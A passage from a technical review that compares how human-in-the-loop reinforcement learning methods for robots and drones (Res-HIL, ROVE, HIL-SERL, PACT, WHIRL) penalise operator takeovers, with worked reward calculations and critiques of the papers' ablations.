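The agent with only the penalty flew acceptably while the expert was there to help but often crashed otherwise. Wang and colleagues explain that the first sum leaves out the situations in which the expert always takes over, so the agent never learns to fly in them. The agent also had less incentive to fly independently, because the returns it learned from included the expert's good flying.

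The drop from 42% to 0% shows that imitation was essential. The penalty's contribution is unclear because the researchers didn't run the method with imitation but no penalty, or with a penalty other than 5. They also trained a real drone with a human operator, starting from a pretrained policy. The operator's share of control fell substantially, but they considered it too dangerous to test the drone without the operator.

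### A penalty that fades over three steps

*Res-HIL* charges the agent's own steps. It starts with a frozen imitation policy and trains a second network to add corrections to its actions. If the person takes over after step t, the rewards of the last few steps become

new reward at step t − i = old reward − λρⁱ, for i = 0, 1, …, I − 1

The experiments used λ = 0.05, ρ = 0.6 and I = 3, so the last three steps before a takeover lose 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018. At seven steps per second, these steps cover less than half a second. Only the first two takeovers in an episode incur a penalty. The task reward is 10 for success and −2 at the end of a failed episode.

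The fading is meant to reflect doubt about whether the earlier steps caused the takeover. But the agent learns from the sum of all later rewards, which doesn't fade in the same way. With the method's discount factor of 0.97, and assuming that the takeover can no longer be averted, the penalties add up as follows:

| Steps before the takeover | Penalty on this step | Discounted penalties from this step on |
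|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.094 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.091 |
| 13 | 0 | 0.069 |

The third step before the takeover has the smallest individual penalty but the largest total, because all three penalties still lie ahead. An agent that changes course there can avoid all of them, while at the last step it can avoid only 0.05. The window therefore gives the agent a slightly stronger reason to act early, which is probably useful. A harmless third step still gets blamed, except to the extent that other attempts show it needn't lead to a takeover.

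In the ablation, the researchers removed one component at a time on an easy peg-insertion task. They tested each policy from 50 starting positions.

| Version | Success | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 100% | 8 minutes |
| Corrections don't start at zero | 100% | 16 minutes |
| No reward shaping | 92% | Stopped at 30 minutes |
| No imitation of the person | 20% | Stopped at 30 minutes |

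Without reward shaping, the agent also kept needing help throughout training, which is a large effect for such a small penalty. One takeover subtracts 0.098 in total, while a single wasted step just before success lowers the discounted return by 10 × (1 − 0.97) = 0.3. The failure penalty is 2, about twenty times the total for a takeover. The paper introduces both penalties as reward shaping and doesn't say whether the third version kept the failure penalty, so some or all of the benefit may come from that penalty.

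### How many takeovers outweigh a success

The full cost of one takeover is

λ(1 + ρ + … + ρᴵ⁻¹) = λ(1 − ρᴵ)/(1 − ρ)

Suppose success earns 1, λ is 0.1, ρ is 0.5, and the penalty covers three steps. One takeover then costs 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.175. Without discounting, a successful episode is worth

| Takeovers | No cap | Only the first two count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
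| 5 | 0.125 | 0.65 |
| 6 | −0.05 | 0.65 |
| 10 | −0.75 | 0.65 |

After six takeovers, the penalties outweigh the reward for success. If nobody takes over when the robot stands still, standing still earns 0 and is the better choice. An untrained robot may well need six takeovers per attempt, so the penalty could stop it from trying before it has learned the task.

Discounting makes the problem worse because takeovers often come early and success comes last. With a discount factor of 0.97, a success 100 steps away is worth only 0.05 now, so the penalty for a single takeover at the start, about 0.17, would outweigh it.

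The cap limits the total penalty, but takeovers after the second add nothing to it. In a task with several stages, an agent that still needs a lot of help reaches the cap in the first stage, so its mistakes in later stages go unpenalised. The penalty for a failed episode addresses the problem more directly, because a robot that stands still also loses reward.

With the values in *Res-HIL*, the cap has little effect. Success earns a reward of 10, which 102 takeovers would cancel without discounting. The longest average time for a successful attempt was about eight seconds, or 58 steps. Discounted to the start of such an attempt, the reward is worth 1.7, and 17 takeovers would cancel it.

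A penalty on every step can also discourage takeovers without penalizing them specifically. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) gives a reward of 10 for success and −0.05 for every other step. A mistake that takes 20 steps to repair therefore adds a penalty of 1, whether the robot or the person repairs it. This is ten times the penalty for a takeover in *Res-HIL*.

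### Waiting until the operator has adapted

*ROVE* (2026) trains a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. The operator wears motion-capture equipment and must match the robot's pose before taking over. Even skilled operators hesitate at first or pull the hand back, so the first part of the takeover may be no better than what the robot was doing.

The system divides each episode with a takeover into the robot's own attempt, the operator's adaptation, and the recovery. Every step carries a penalty of 1 until the task is done. The penalty is 500 for the last step of the adaptation and for the last step of an attempt in which the robot fails by itself. Rewards are not discounted.

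Suppose the operator needs 30 steps to adapt and another 100 to finish the task. The remaining rewards add up to roughly

| Moment | Penalty at the end of adaptation | Penalty at the start of the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps before the takeover | −640 | −640 |
| Just after the takeover starts | −630 | −130 |
| Recovery starts | −100 | −100 |

The penalty lowers the value of the robot's own steps equally in both columns, so its placement only changes the value given to the operator's fumbling. If the penalty comes at the start of the takeover, the fumbling is valued almost as highly as the recovery, and the robot may learn to imitate it. The method makes this more likely because its value estimates are deliberately biased towards the better outcomes in the data.

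The researchers tested the timing on one task, in which the robot erased marks from a whiteboard. They also varied the critic's horizon, which is the number of actual rewards it adds up before using its own estimate for the rest.

| Horizon | Penalty | Successes in 20 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 16 steps | End of adaptation | 16 (80%) |
| 50 steps | End of adaptation | 13 (65%) |
| 50 steps | Start of the takeover | 10 (50%) |

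The paper lists the last result as 30 points below the default, but half of that drop came with the longer horizon alone. The fair comparison for timing is 65% against 50%, a difference of three successes out of 20, which could easily be chance. The explanation is plausible, but a difference this small is weak evidence for it.

The complete method improved over three rounds of practice, from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task and from 57% to 87% at putting bread into a toaster. HG-DAgger, which copied everything the operator did, ended up worse than the policy it started from on both tasks.

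*ROVE* and *Res-HIL* also differ in how heavily they penalize a takeover. In *ROVE*, an attempt that the operator rescues receives the same penalty as a failed one. In *Res-HIL*, a rescued attempt with one takeover earns 9.9 out of 10, while a failed one ends with −2. Both systems learned their tasks, but neither paper reports results for a larger or smaller penalty.

### Storing the takeover without a penalty

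HIL-SERL has no takeover penalty. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) give the robot a positive reward when a trained classifier recognises success and 0 otherwise, so the steps before a takeover get 0, like any other step where the task is unfinished. The person's corrections become training data for the same off-policy algorithm that RLIF uses. Half of each training batch comes from 20 to 30 demonstrations and the other half from practice.

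In the original experiments, robots trained this way reached near-perfect success on almost all tasks after one to two and a half hours, including assembling a timing belt and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as robots trained by imitation learning on the same amount of human data, and they were 1.8 times as fast. So a takeover penalty isn't necessary when there is a task reward and the person's corrections are good enough to lead the robot to it.

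*Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of takeovers to train a simulated robot to install windows. The robot reached 100% success after three hours of training, with 12 to 15 minutes of human control. It plans ten actions at a time, and its critic gives all ten a single rating. If the person takes over halfway through, that rating covers both the robot's mistake and the person's repair, so the critic can't rate the mistake lower than the repair.

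Even when every step has its own record, a mistake may get credit for the rescue that followed. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this on five real-robot tasks by comparing HIL-SERL's value estimates for bad stretches before takeovers with the discounted reward that followed. The estimates were too high on every task, by 0.02 to 0.11. The reward included the person's help, so the robot alone would probably have earned even less.

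Their method, PACT, lowers these estimates. A network trained on 20 demonstrations estimates from the camera images and the robot's pose how far the task has progressed. If its estimate falls by more than 0.045 within four steps, PACT marks that stretch until progress resumes or the person takes over. It then subtracts up to

max(Q(s, robot's action) − Q(s, person's action), 0)

from the value targets in that stretch, where s is the state at the takeover. If the critic rates the robot's action at 0.6 and the person's at 0.5, the last marked step loses 0.1 and the first loses 0.005. If the critic already prefers the person's action, nothing changes. The size of the penalty therefore adjusts itself to the critic's error, and a designer doesn't have to choose it in advance.

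PACT succeeded in 82.5% of attempts on average, compared with 58% for HIL-SERL, and the person's share of control fell from 47% to 32%. PACT also trains the policy to move towards the person's action and away from its own. On an insertion task, the full method reached a 90% success rate after 30 minutes. It reached 80% without this extra training and 60% without the corrected values, so correcting the values mattered more on this task than copying the person.

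But the formula assumes that the person's action is better, which was often untrue in the recordings of Teegavarapu and colleagues. If the critic correctly rates the robot's action higher, PACT still lowers the robot's values. Liu and colleagues also didn't compare their adjustable penalty with a fixed one.

### Predicting what the operator would avoid

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, keep takeovers out of the rewards and value targets and use them to train the policy directly. In their method, WHIRL, an operator supervises a robot hand with 16 joints and presses a foot pedal to take control. A small world model learns to predict the next state, the reward, whether the episode will end, and the probability that the person will be in control at the next step. The policy is trained partly to maximise

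predicted reward − probability of ending − 0.4 × probability of human control − uncertainty about the next state

The critic learns from the task reward, not the takeover probability. Yin and colleagues argue that a penalty in the reward would let one operator's habits affect all the value estimates. An overcautious operator could then make the robot avoid harmless situations, and the designer would have to balance the penalty against the success reward for each task.

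The drawback of WHIRL's penalty is that it covers only one step ahead, which is 0.05 seconds for the robot arm. If the robot approaches an object badly and the operator steps in two seconds later, WHIRL doesn't penalize the approach unless its model also predicts a takeover there. If the penalty were part of the reward, temporal-difference updates would carry it back to the approach. The takeover label also marks every step on which the person stays in control, so the model learns to treat the middle of a good recovery as risky.

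| Task | Same system without the world model | WHIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Pick up a Lego piece | 23 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Pick and place | 18 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Pull a drawer | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Open a drawer, put an object in, close it | 12 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

On the drawer-pulling task, the person's share of control at the end of training was 1.8% with the world model and 11.3% without it. These results come from one training run per method and task, with one operator who knew which method was running.

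The table doesn't isolate the effect of the takeover prediction, because the world model also helps to train the critic. On two tasks, the researchers kept the world model but set the weight of 0.4 to zero. The robot then took longer to reach the point where it hardly needed help. They report this only as training curves, so the effect on final success is unknown.

### Comparisons that are still missing

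| System | Steps before a takeover | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Drone of Wang and colleagues | Task reward only | −5 on each, plus the task reward |
| *Res-HIL* | −0.05, −0.03 and −0.018 on the last three | Task reward, and the policy copies them |
| *ROVE* | −1 each | −1 each, and −500 once the operator has adapted |
| HIL-SERL | Task reward only | Task reward only |
| PACT | Lower value targets where progress fell | Task reward, and the policy copies the first action |
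| WHIRL | Task reward, but the policy avoids predicted takeovers | The same |

All of these systems learned at least some of their tasks, so a system with a task reward evidently doesn't need one particular penalty size or placement. Both the task reward and imitation of the person can make up for a badly placed penalty. Imitation made the larger difference in the *Res-HIL* ablation, and the drone kept crashing without it.

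None of these papers runs a controlled comparison of penalising the last step, spreading the penalty over several steps, and placing it where progress fell. Such a test would need real people, because the right window depends on how late they react. The people recorded by Teegavarapu and colleagues seemed to respond to about nine steps, three times as many as *Res-HIL* penalises. If discomfort builds up over a whole episode, even nine steps may be too few.

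The papers don't vary the size of the penalty either. A useful experiment would hold the success reward at 1 and try takeover penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, with and without a cap. Keeping the failure penalty the same throughout would also answer the question that the ablation of *Res-HIL* leaves open. Testing WHIRL's central claim would require a different experiment, which uses the same takeover prediction in the reward in one run and only in the policy's training in another. Yin and colleagues argue against putting the prediction in the reward but didn't try it.
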